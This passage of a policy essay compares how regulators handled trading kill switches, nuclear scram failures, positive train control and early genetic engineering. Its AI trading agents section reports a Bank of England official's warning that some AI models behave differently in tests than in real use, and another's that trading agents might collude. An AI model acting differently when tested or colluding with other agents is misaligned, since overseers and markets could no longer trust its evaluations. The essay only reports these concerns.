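The source code provision caused the most trouble. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash crash fears subvert trade secret protection of source code* (2016) explains that the code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, and that a firm can challenge a subpoena. The CFTC replied in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), that it had never meant to collect code routinely. To obtain it under the revision, the agency would need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners, not just their staff. The industry's trade association, FIA (2016), still objected to the source code requirement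 and questioned the special call.

The CFTC made other concessions too. It reduced the three sets of checks to two and narrowed the rule to about 120 firms, after some commenters had estimated that it would cover thousands. It also replaced the firms' annual reports on their risk controls with a yearly certification. That change may have weakened the rule, because a signed certification had not exposed the gaps in Knight's controls.

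The dispute over source code largely distracted from the kill switch. A firm can prove that it is able to stop its orders without revealing how it decides what to trade. Source code could help investigators after a failure, but an inspector reading Knight's code beforehand would have had to spot a flaw in a function the firm no longer used.

### The argument that firms already had controls

In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw Regulation AT. The provision for access to source code without a subpoena was one reason, but the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also rejected registration and the detailed list of controls.

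The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, since when futures markets had grown by more than half and gone through record volatility. This is the usual objection to prescriptive rules, and it is often a good one for fast-changing technology, but it is less convincing for controls as basic as a cap on order size. The control missing at Citigroup two years later was such a cap, which had been in place in New York for nine years.

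Commissioner Brian Quintenz argued that the rule was unnecessary because exchanges and trading firms had every reason to protect themselves. He believed that every futures exchange already had suitable controls. There was some evidence for this. FIA had published guidance on risk controls since April 2010, before the flash crash, and told the CFTC that its surveys showed widespread adoption of price limits and trading halts.

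Self-interest explains why most firms have controls. But Knight had the same incentive, and nobody at the firm noticed that its risk monitor could not block an order. A firm also has less reason to prevent losses that fall on others. Citigroup's $48 million loss did not include what the sudden fall in share prices across Europe cost others.

Rostin Behnam, one of the two dissenting commissioners, cited an episode in September and October 2019, when data traffic in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange then raised its penalties for excessive messages and began to disconnect repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the episode. Quintenz could equally have cited it, since the exchange solved the problem without a federal rule. The other dissenter, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of Regulation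 AT might have been "a bridge too far" but wanted to keep working on the rest.

The same day, the CFTC proposed three "risk principles" to replace Regulation AT. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) records a 4–1 vote for them, and the CFTC adopted them that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, must apply controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The controls must be "reasonably designed", a phrase that had left brokers unsure what the SEC's market access rule required.

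Behnam pointed out that the principles were three sentences long and that the CFTC itself said exchanges might already comply. The principles do not require trading firms to have a kill switch. Many firms and exchanges have one anyway, but no federal rule for US futures markets specifies what it must stop or how quickly.

### Halting the whole market

The United States does require a much blunter control, the market-wide circuit breaker, which pauses all trading in shares when prices fall too far. The exchanges introduced it in 1988 in response to the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day.

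By 2010 the lowest threshold for a market-wide trading halt was a 10% fall in the Dow. The flash crash of May 6 did not reach it, because the index fell about 9% below its previous close and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC found that one large automated sell order had helped to set off the fall, and that its interaction with other algorithms had left the market with few buyers. A smaller control at the Chicago futures exchange interrupted the slide by automatically pausing trading in the key share-index contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

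Regulators then approved lower market-wide thresholds, which took effect in 2013. Trading now pauses for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

These thresholds were first put to real use in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and each time trading stopped and restarted as planned. No fall reached the 13% threshold. The pauses, which are meant to give people time to think, did not prevent further losses, and the market closed 12% down on March 16. Nobody can know how those days would have gone without them.

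A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing why prices are falling, so it should work just as well if the cause is an AI system. But it does not replace a firm's own controls. On the morning Knight failed, the market as a whole was not close to the 7% fall that triggers a market-wide halt.

### AI trading agents

An AI agent that trades for a European investment firm is probably already subject to the kill switch rule. The legal definition of algorithmic trading covers any system in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The definition applies whether the computer runs a fixed formula or a language model.

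The testing rules are a worse fit. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner", which is a very demanding standard for a language model. The firm must also understand the software it buys well enough to take full responsibility for it, even when renting a model from a company that keeps the details secret.

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on June 30, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents could make a market panic worse if they respond in similar ways to the same events (Breeden, 2026). Controls at individual firms might miss this danger. Suppose fifty firms use agents built on the same model, and bad news leads each firm's agent to sell $200 million of shares. None would breach a $1 billion limit, but the market would have to absorb $10 billion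 of sales at once. One firm's kill switch would stop only a fiftieth of those sales. If all fifty firms used theirs, the selling would stop, but the market might also lose many of its buyers.

Breeden therefore raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives, and noted that having a person approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic" and that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. This difference in behavior is a problem for any rule that relies on testing before deployment.

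The evidence is at an early stage. Trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, according to Breeden, so there has been little opportunity for a near miss. By contrast, the SEC had a handful of real accidents to extrapolate from when it proposed its market access rule in 2010. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

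The Bank of England's position has changed quickly, though so far only in speeches and assessments. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By June it was questioning whether its existing rules were enough, which Seers (2026), also for Reuters, described as a potential shift after years of insisting that they were. On September 30 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz (2026).

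In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, added that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee also assessed that month how agents at different institutions could affect markets by responding to similar information (summarised in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026), but neither this assessment nor Hall's comments are binding on trading firms.

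If the Bank turns the idea into a rule, it will have to decide what a market-wide switch should stop. Halting all trading is simple and doesn't require knowing who is using AI, but it also shuts out investors whose buying might steady prices. Halting only the AI agents would be less disruptive, but whoever held the switch would need to know within seconds, across every firm, which orders came from agents and which agents shared a model. European firms must already be able to trace each of their own orders to an algorithm, but the kill switch rule does not require anyone to combine that information across firms.

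## Nuclear reactors: planning for the shutdown system itself to fail

European exchanges must be able to cancel a trading firm's orders when the firm cannot. US nuclear regulators faced the need for a similar backup decades earlier. American power reactors had automatic emergency shutdown systems long before any of them had a major accident. In 1969 an adviser warned that such a system could fail, and the regulator took fifteen years to require protection against that.

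### How a reactor shuts down

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core stops the reaction. Engineers call a rapid insertion of all the rods a "scram".

A scram normally starts automatically when power, pressure, water level or another monitored condition passes a pre-set limit. Several separate channels, each with its own sensor and wiring, monitor each condition. In a common arrangement, the reactor scrams when any two of four channels show a reading past the limit, so a single faulty channel can neither shut the plant down needlessly nor prevent a shutdown. Operators can also scram the reactor by hand.

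In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods drop when circuit breakers cut the current. Lochbaum (2018) explains this in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry. In a boiling water reactor, high-pressure water drives the rods up from below in about three seconds. Both designs are meant to "fail safe", so a loss of electric power causes a scram.

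A scram stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, so the core still needs cooling. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control rods went in within seconds, but the core partly melted after cooling failed.

### Required before the first major accident

Three Mile Island was the first major accident at a US commercial plant. Eight years earlier, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had formally required automatic shutdown in its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. The AEC had published a draft in 1967, and the final version largely codified what it already expected of plants seeking a licence.

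The criteria required that no single failure be able to disable the protection system. The system had to go to a safe state if it lost power, and operators had to be able to test it while the reactor ran. Each reactor also needed two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, based on different principles. For the second, operators usually add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the water. But only one of the two had to be able to handle a sudden upset.

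Designers could foresee the need for all this because they could calculate how fast power would rise if nothing absorbed the neutrons. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, already had emergency rods. Around 1950 the government's safety advisers were alarmed that its plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, might run away explosively, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

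The 1971 criteria were anticipatory for commercial power but not for reactors in general, because early test reactors had already had accidents. In 1958 an experimental reactor in Idaho had an accident because the same instruments both controlled and protected it, so one fault made both functions fail. In 1961 a small army reactor, also in Idaho, killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod too far out.

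The AEC used licensing to turn this knowledge into requirements. A company had to describe its safety design to the agency and receive a permit before it could build a plant, so officials could ask about failures that had not yet happened.

### A failure that redundancy does not prevent

The AEC listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems among the matters the criteria left unsettled.

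Redundancy makes total failure less likely because the failure probabilities of independent parts multiply. If two breakers each fail to open once in 1,000 attempts, and one failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail, they will fail together once in a million attempts. If they have the same manufacturing defect, they may fail together once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures.

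In February 1969, E. P. Epler, a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several backup components at once, could prevent a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods that shuts a reactor down. The danger would come during an ordinary upset, such as a pump failure or a turbine shutdown. If the rods stayed out while the reactor lost its normal cooling, pressure could rise high enough to threaten the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the core could start to melt within minutes. Regulators call an upset in which the reactor fails to scram an "anticipated transient without scram".

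Such a failure had already occurred at the Kahl reactor in Germany, where a routine test in 1963 revealed that all the relays meant to trigger a scram had stuck. The fullest account is in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), a staff report from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. The relays were new, and their manufacturer had not properly heat-cured a protective coating. They passed a test on installation, but in the next two weeks the heat of normal operation hardened the coating and glued the contacts shut. The fail-safe design relied on the contacts opening when the power was cut, and they no longer did.

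By the spring of 1972, AEC staff were planning to impose requirements on new plants, as a letter from the advisory committee's chairman shows (Siess, 1972). Under the formal position they published in September 1973, plants applying for construction permits after October 1976 would need a second, separate shutdown system of a different design. Many earlier plants would have to show they could withstand a failure to scram.

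### The dispute over probability

The reactor manufacturers had concluded from their own studies that a failure to scram could burst the reactor vessel or its piping, but they opposed the requirements because they considered the event too improbable to design for. In 1977 the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, ran an article on the subject subtitled "Impact of a Nonproblem".

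The NRC staff set three estimates side by side in 1978. Each gives the chance that the scram system fails when needed:

| Estimate | Experience counted | Failures counted | Chance of failure, at 50% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC staff, 1973 | about 1,600 reactor-years, including naval reactors | 2 | 69 in a million | 160 in a million |
| EPRI | about 110,000 scrams and tests, including naval reactors | 0 | 3 in a million | 13 in a million |
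| NRC staff, 1978 | about 700 reactor-years, commercial reactors only | 1 | 110 in a million | 300 in a million |

The NRC based its figure on the failure at Kahl, the only one in 700 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a fault stays hidden for half a month on average, or 1/24 of a year. That gives a chance of 1/700 × 1/24, or about 60 in a million, that the shutdown system would fail when needed. The staff's figure is higher because a single failure is weak evidence, and the true rate could easily be worse.

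EPRI left Kahl out, arguing that the manufacturer had fixed the fault. The NRC staff replied that if a system can fail in ten ways, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years, eliminating one improves its reliability by only a tenth. That was a good answer, since nobody knew how many other ways the system could fail. EPRI also relied heavily on the navy's record, which was classified and which the staff thought EPRI had misread. The staff also found an error that had made EPRI's estimate too low by a factor of two.

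Each side calculated the annual risk by multiplying its estimated failure rate by the number of upsets a year that would be dangerous without a scram. The NRC staff expected six such upsets a year at each reactor and, allowing for improvements in future plants, used a failure rate of 30 in a million. That gives about 200 failures per million reactor-years, or one every fifty years for a hundred reactors. EPRI expected three upsets a year and used its own failure rate, which gives 9 failures per million reactor-years.

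The staff's target was 1 per million, so even the industry's numbers were above it for plants with no other protection. Experience could not show whose estimate was closer. Proving a failure rate of one in a million, even at 50% confidence, would have taken 58,000 reactor-years without a failure, or nearly 400 years with the roughly 150 power reactors then running worldwide.

After an outside review found that the government's main study of reactor risk greatly understated its own uncertainty, the staff dropped the numerical target in December 1978 and based its case on engineering judgement. Three months later, the accident at Three Mile Island made the staff reconsider the requirements for pressurized water reactors. In *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?*, NRC official Hanauer (1979) complained that a solution had "seemed assured several times". The staff issued another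 set of proposed requirements in March 1980.

### Browns Ferry, June 1980

On June 28, 1980, operators at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama scrammed the reactor from about a third of full power as part of a routine shutdown. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 control rods, all on the east side of the core, did not go all the way in. A second attempt left 59 partly out, and a third left 47. The fourth scram, which was automatic, inserted the rest about fifteen minutes after the first.

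An NRC analyst traced the failure to plumbing that the rods shared (Lanik, 1981, *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*). As a rod goes in, its drive pushes water out into a large pipe. The pipe serving the east side was already nearly full, so the water had nowhere to go. Float switches should have triggered a shutdown before the pipe got that full, but they were in a tank on the west side. The east pipe drained into that tank through about 150 feet of narrow, almost level pipe, so the east pipe could fill without setting off the switches. Nobody established for certain why it had filled.

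This was a fairly mild near miss. Cooling stayed normal, and more than half the rods went in on the first attempt. The NRC staff had judged in 1978 that inserting half the rods would almost certainly keep pressure within limits, although the position of those rods in the core mattered.

It was still awkward for the manufacturers, who had argued that any common-mode failure would most likely be in the electrical equipment. Reviewers of the mechanical side had mostly studied the individual rod drives and paid less attention to the pipes the drives emptied into. The plant had no procedure for a failed scram. Inspectors found no violations there (NRC, 1980), which suggests that the rules had a gap as well as the plant.

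Within five days the NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to check their pipes for water and to train staff to handle a failed scram. Further orders followed. Investigators also found that a gradual loss of air pressure could let water leak into the pipes on both sides and disable the whole scram system within minutes.

### Salem, February 1983

The NRC proposed a rule in November 1981 but had not adopted it when the shutdown system failed at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 25, 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system correctly signalled two circuit breakers to open. Opening either one would have dropped the control rods, but neither opened. Operators shut down the reactor manually less than half a minute later.

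Inspectors then discovered that the automatic system had also failed on February 22. The operators had scrammed the reactor by hand that time too, but nobody had noticed the failure, and the plant had restarted with the faulty breakers. According to Lochbaum, poor maintenance had turned the lubricant in both breakers into something like glue. The manual scram worked because it also activated a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use.

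The operators were lucky that the reactor was at low power and that they were already at the right control panel. According to the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, if nobody acted, pressure would pass a safety limit in about 100 seconds in a Westinghouse reactor like Salem's, and in 70 or 47 seconds in reactors from the other two manufacturers. NRC staff held that a plant's safety should not depend on human action in the first ten minutes.

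After the Salem events, NRC staff estimated the failure rate for Westinghouse plants at 200 in a million, nearly seventy times EPRI's estimate. In July 1983 the NRC sent every plant a list of changes to make in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*.

### The 1984 rule

The NRC published its final rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, on June 26, 1984. The rule was anticipatory because no failure to scram had yet damaged a US commercial reactor, although the near misses had made it much harder to oppose.

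Every pressurized water reactor needed separate equipment to shut off the turbine and start the backup water supply to the steam generators if a scram failed. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox, which were less able to relieve high pressure, also needed a second electrical system for triggering a scram. Boiling water reactors needed a second way to trigger insertion of the control rods, a system able to inject enough boron to stop the reaction, and an automatic cut-off that would reduce power by stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core. Operators had to justify any installation schedule that ran past their second refuelling after July 1984.

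The rule required less than the AEC staff had wanted in 1973, which was a complete second shutdown system. The staff had since dropped that demand, partly because nobody had proposed a fully acceptable design. The rule's backup scram would not have solved the problem at Browns Ferry, because it pushes water into the same pipes. The rule also did not require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants like Salem. The NRC dealt with the specific faults at those two plants through separate orders and letters.

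Lochbaum therefore calls the rule "too little, too late" and argues that the risk fell for other reasons. The NRC's 2003 review partly supports this. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor in 1983 to one per reactor every two years after 1997. This decline, which began before the rule, cut the risk almost tenfold by itself. Better breakers also reduced the risk.

But fewer scrams and better breakers only make a failure less likely. The rule's boron systems and pump cut-offs would limit the damage if one happened anyway. It is uncertain how well they would work, because the NRC had recorded no complete scram failure between 1984 and its review. At many boiling water reactors, an operator still has to start the boron injection, in the worst case within about two minutes. NRC analysts estimated the chance of a mistake at 5% to 50%.

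### Why the second layer took fifteen years

Engineers could anticipate a failed scram because they could calculate its consequences before one happened. They could not calculate its probability with any confidence, yet the regulator let the dispute center on that probability. The staff loosened its target from 1 event per 10 million reactor-years in 1973 to 1 per million in 1978 and 1 per 100,000 by 1983. EPRI's uncorrected estimate would just have met the last target.

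Cost-benefit analysis was also inconclusive. In 1978 the staff estimated that the changes would cost between $1 million and $43 million per plant, and that avoiding accidents would be worth between $1 million and $47 million. The industry expected higher costs.

Delay also did the industry little harm. According to *No Undue Risk*, an official NRC history, the AEC and later the NRC generally let plants operate while staff investigated a problem common to many of them, unless it seemed to pose an undue risk. The regulator therefore had to show that a change was needed, and the plants didn't have to prove that their scram systems were reliable enough. The staff had known since 1973 that a few years of operating experience couldn't settle how reliable those systems were. If it could have, this arrangement might have been reasonable.

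Nichols and Wildavsky make a reasonable case for caution in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warning that each new safety device interacts with the rest of a plant and can create new hazards. A backup scram system, for example, can shut down a reactor needlessly. But the NRC found in 2003 that the new equipment had caused fewer needless shutdowns than it had expected, so the rule had cost less than forecast.

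Waiting carried an appreciable risk, by the staff's own estimate. In 1978 the staff estimated that there was about a 1% chance of a failed scram causing a meltdown somewhere in the country over the next three years, roughly the same as the chance of a meltdown from all other causes combined. That estimate assumed that plants would make most of the necessary changes by 1981, but the NRC didn't adopt the rule until 1984.

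## Automatic train stops in the United States: recommended for decades, required after a crash

The dispute over reactor shutdown systems dragged on because nobody could prove how often they would fail. On American railroads, by contrast, investigators repeatedly documented accidents in which train drivers missed red signals or took curves too fast. In 1970 they asked the railroad regulator to look into automatic controls. Congress required such controls in 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railroads finished installing them in 2020.

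### How positive train control works

Positive train control is a system that slows or stops a train when its driver fails to. US law defines it by the accidents it must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Railroads may choose the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), a briefing for Congress, describes the main designs.

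A computer on the locomotive needs the train's position, its speed and how far it has permission to travel. Satellite positioning or transponders along the track give the position. The railroad sends the speed limits and the point where the train's permission ends, which is often the next red signal. The computer then calculates the train's stopping distance, which depends on its speed, its weight, the slope, the condition of the brakes and the grip of the wheels. A large freight train can need several miles to stop.

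The result is a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. If a train can slow at a steady rate *a*, its speed at a distance *d* from the stopping point must be no more than √(2*ad*). A train that loses 1 mph every second needs about 2,100 feet to stop from 54 mph, but a quarter of that from 27 mph. When the train's speed gets too close to the curve, the computer warns the driver. If the driver does not slow down, the computer applies the brakes.

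This limit is pre-set, but the computer recalculates it as the train moves. The driver controls the train until the last moment when braking would still work.

### What the investigators asked for

Simpler automatic stops already existed. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 railroads to install them on about 5,000 miles of track, and from 1947 any train running at 80 mph or more needed either automatic control or signals displayed in the cab. The equipment was expensive, and as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, regulators let the railroads remove much of it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) describes this history in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule it eventually wrote.

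On August 20, 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. In 1970 it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) only to study whether to require automatic control at points where passenger trains have to pass other trains. The board first asked for a binding national standard in 1987, after a 1986 collision near Boston injured 153 people. It therefore spent 21 years asking for a mandate before it got one, not the forty years that some accounts claim.

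The board argued that people will always make mistakes. Sumwalt (2018), the board's chairman, told Congress that fatigue, sleep disorders, medication and distraction were among the causes of these accidents. Better training and stricter rules can make such errors rarer, and the FRA credits them with substantially reducing risk, but they cannot stop a train whose driver has fallen asleep.

The technology was available too. Railroads tested early versions fairly successfully in the 1980s, then dropped them in 1993 "with little or no public explanation", according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, installed a full system on parts of its line between Boston and Washington between 2000 and 2002.

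### Why the regulator refused

The FRA did not require the system because of its cost. Reports in 1994, 1999 and 2004 all found that the safety benefits could not justify the expense. In 1994 the FRA estimated that equipping the national network would cost at least $859 million and save $34.5 million a year in avoided accidents. The system would take 25 years to pay for itself, even with no maintenance costs.

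The NTSB replied in its *Safety Recommendation* (1994) that these savings were "vastly understated", because one serious passenger accident could cost more than $34.5 million in lawsuits alone. It also wanted the FRA to count business benefits, such as lower fuel use and more trains on the same track. It warned that such systems would "never be economically justified" if safety was the only benefit counted.

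The FRA did count business benefits in 2004, at Congress's request. If its contractor's assumptions were right, an advanced system would produce total benefits of $2.1 billion to $3.9 billion a year, with less than 1% coming from rail safety. Most of the gains would come from faster, more reliable freight service, which would save shippers money and take trucks off the roads. The railroads would pay $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion to install the system and get back at most $202 million a year.

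The railroads disputed most of these benefits. But even if the contractor was right, the railroads had little reason to install the system voluntarily, because they would pay for it and others would get most of the benefits. That is a standard argument for regulation. The FRA nevertheless continued to encourage voluntary adoption, and its acting head told a senator that the technology would become more affordable.

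By 2010 the FRA estimated that equipment and development alone would cost $4.8 billion. The comparison isn't exact, since the systems and the amount of track differed. But the FRA acknowledged that the lower figures it had received in 2004 were too optimistic and had left out installation.

### Chatsworth

On the afternoon of September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train left Chatsworth station in Los Angeles. A signal about a mile ahead was red because a freight train was approaching on the same track. The driver had passed two yellow signals that warned of a possible stop, but was exchanging text messages with a teenage railroad enthusiast. The train passed the red signal at 44 mph and hit the freight train 27 seconds later. The crash killed 25 people, including the driver, and emergency services took 102 injured passengers to hospital, according to NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train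 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*.

The driver's employer already banned personal phones in the cab, and supervisors had twice reprimanded the driver for breaking the rule. In its full report, the NTSB counted 41 messages sent or received that day while the driver was responsible for a train. It concluded that ordinary supervision could not detect such phone use because nobody else was in the cab. Metrolink later made the offence grounds for immediate dismissal, but a harsher penalty does little to deter a driver who does not expect to be caught.

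The signals worked correctly, but nothing connected them to the train's brakes, just as nothing connected Knight Capital's risk monitor to its trading system. The board found that positive train control would have stopped the train before the red signal. If the brakes could slow the train by 1 mph every second, the computer would have had to apply them about twenty seconds before the train reached the signal, when the driver was still speeding up.

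Congress passed the mandate within three weeks of the Chatsworth crash, and the president signed it on October 16, but the bill was well advanced before the crash. A House member had introduced it in May 2007, two years after a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a misaligned switch and hit a parked train. A tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine, and nine people died. The House passed the bill in October 2007, and the Senate passed an amended version on August 1, 2008, six weeks before Chatsworth.

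The Chatsworth crash therefore sped up a law that Congress was already working on. The House and Senate still had to agree on a text, and nobody can know whether they would have done so that year without the crash. Either way, the rule was reactive, because the bill was partly a response to the deaths at Graniteville.

The law covered main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger service, as well as the largest freight railroads' busier lines carrying chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. Railroads had until December 31, 2015, to comply.

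### Twelve years to install

Railroads and suppliers told the FRA from the start that the deadline would be hard to meet. In February 2013 an FRA official could name only four railroads that were perhaps on schedule. Much of the difficulty was that American trains often run on other companies' tracks, so each locomotive had to work with several railroads' systems. The companies also had to find radio frequencies in crowded cities and test many new components together.

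In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed all their equipment by then. By June 2018 the system was running on 66% of the freight mileage where it was required.

People continued to die in the kind of accident that automatic train control was meant to prevent. In December 2013 a commuter train entered a 30 mph curve in New York at about 82 mph, and four passengers died. That line already had an automatic system, but it was designed to keep trains apart and did not enforce the speed limit on the curve. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia at 106 mph on a 50 mph curve, killing eight. Amtrak had left that stretch without automatic control based on a risk analysis.

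Both accidents came before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause them. The delay is harder to excuse for two later accidents. An Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three people, and another hit a stationary freight train in South Carolina in February 2018, also killing people. Railroads were installing the system at both places but had not switched it on, and it would have been running if they had met the 2015 deadline.

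On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles where it was required, across 41 railroads. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. By then, the magazine Trains reported, the safety board had investigated 154 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people. An earlier board count, reported by CNN (2019), also included 6,800 injuries.

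Accidents abroad had already shown that installing a system does not guarantee that it will work. After a fatal derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit found that automatic braking on many curves was set to trigger at speeds too high to prevent derailments. In Spain in 2013, 79 people died on a train whose control system had been switched off because it was not working properly. In Germany in 2016, a commuter train collided with another train after staff had reportedly switched off its system to make up time.

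### What the regulator counted

The FRA had to estimate costs and benefits again when it wrote the detailed rule in 2010, although the law gave it no power to refuse. Its estimates cover twenty years, with future sums reduced by either 3% or 7% a year because money spent or saved later is worth less today:

| | At 3% a year | At 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development | $4.80 billion | $4.07 billion |
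| Maintenance | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$13.21 billion** | **$9.55 billion** |
| Deaths and injuries avoided | $473 million | $309 million |
| Damage, delay and clean-up avoided | $201 million | $131 million |
| **Total safety benefit** | **$674 million** | **$440 million** |
| Cost per dollar of benefit | $19.60 | $21.70 |

The FRA valued each life saved at $6 million, which puts the loss from the 25 deaths at Chatsworth at $150 million. The system would cost about $880 million a year, so counting deaths alone, it would have to prevent roughly six such crashes every year for its benefits to match its cost.

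The totals leave out business benefits and the shift of freight from road to rail. The FRA thought these might be large. Its examples included fuel savings of $175 million a year and, by 2022, savings of $744 million a year from fewer highway accidents. It calculated that, with such gains included, benefits could match costs in 18 years at the lower discount rate or 24 years at the higher one.

But those gains depended on additions to the basic system. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2018 that the version most railroads were installing would bring them little or no business benefit. The railroads had decided that the more advanced version, which tracks every train continuously and helps dispatchers schedule them, was not worth the extra cost. The FRA itself warned that cautious automatic braking might at first reduce the number of trains a line could carry. So the omission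 probably made less difference than the FRA's illustrations suggest.

### Whether the money was well spent

Ellig and Horney make the fullest criticism in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (2016), a paper from the Mercatus Center, which is generally sceptical of regulation. They found that Congress's hearings and committee reports virtually ignored the FRA's 2004 study and contained very little analysis of other ways to prevent the same accidents. They also point out that the safety board has no duty to weigh costs against benefits. It investigates a crash and recommends whatever would have prevented it, so it will tend to favour a remedy like this one almost regardless of cost.

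The figures on rail deaths support them. In the ten years to February 2016, 7,695 people died in rail-related accidents, of whom 95% were trespassers or people hit at road crossings. Only 75 were passengers, and not all of those died in collisions or derailments. The Congressional Research Service suggested that sensors that stop trains when a crossing is blocked might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains. Main-line collisions also fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, mostly without positive train control, so there were fewer left to prevent.

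The board replied with an economic argument that relied on business benefits the chosen system largely does not provide. It also argued on moral grounds, in its 1994 letter, that nobody can fully assess the effect of deaths and injuries in money, and that the risk to crews, passengers and people living near the tracks was unacceptable. Passengers do have a special claim to protection, since they can do nothing about a distracted driver, but that doesn't settle how much to spend on them when the same money might save more people at crossings.

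A better defence is that past accidents may be a poor guide to the worst ones. The chlorine at Graniteville forced about 5,400 people within a mile to leave their homes. A similar leak in a dense city could kill far more than nine people, and an estimate based on the accident record would give that possibility little weight. Accounting for it narrows the gap by an unknown amount, but closing the gap would take a great many avoided deaths.

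Judging by the FRA's own figures, the critics are probably right that the mandate was an expensive way to save lives. Their claim that the money would otherwise have gone to something better is weaker, because Congress was not choosing between train control and safer crossings, and the railroads might have kept the money.

The FRA learned almost nothing new from Chatsworth. It had known for decades how such crashes happened, roughly how often, and what would stop them, and its cost estimates were as unfavourable after the crash as before. It had foreseen the accidents and decided that preventing them cost too much, so better foresight would not have produced an earlier rule. The deaths at Graniteville and Chatsworth made Congress willing to impose that cost, for political reasons that also apply to other disasters.

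## Genetic engineering in the 1970s: restrictions before any known harm

Biologists working on genetic engineering accepted restrictions before anyone had been hurt, whereas Congress required automatic train control only after people had died in crashes that investigators had warned about for decades. In 1974 a group of these biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made safety precautions a condition of its funding.

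The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another. When they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes each time it divides.

Most of this work used *E. coli*, a species that commonly lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The fear was that an altered microbe would escape, perhaps inside a laboratory worker, and cause disease. It might carry a toxin gene, resistance to antibiotics or DNA from a cancer-causing virus.

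### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

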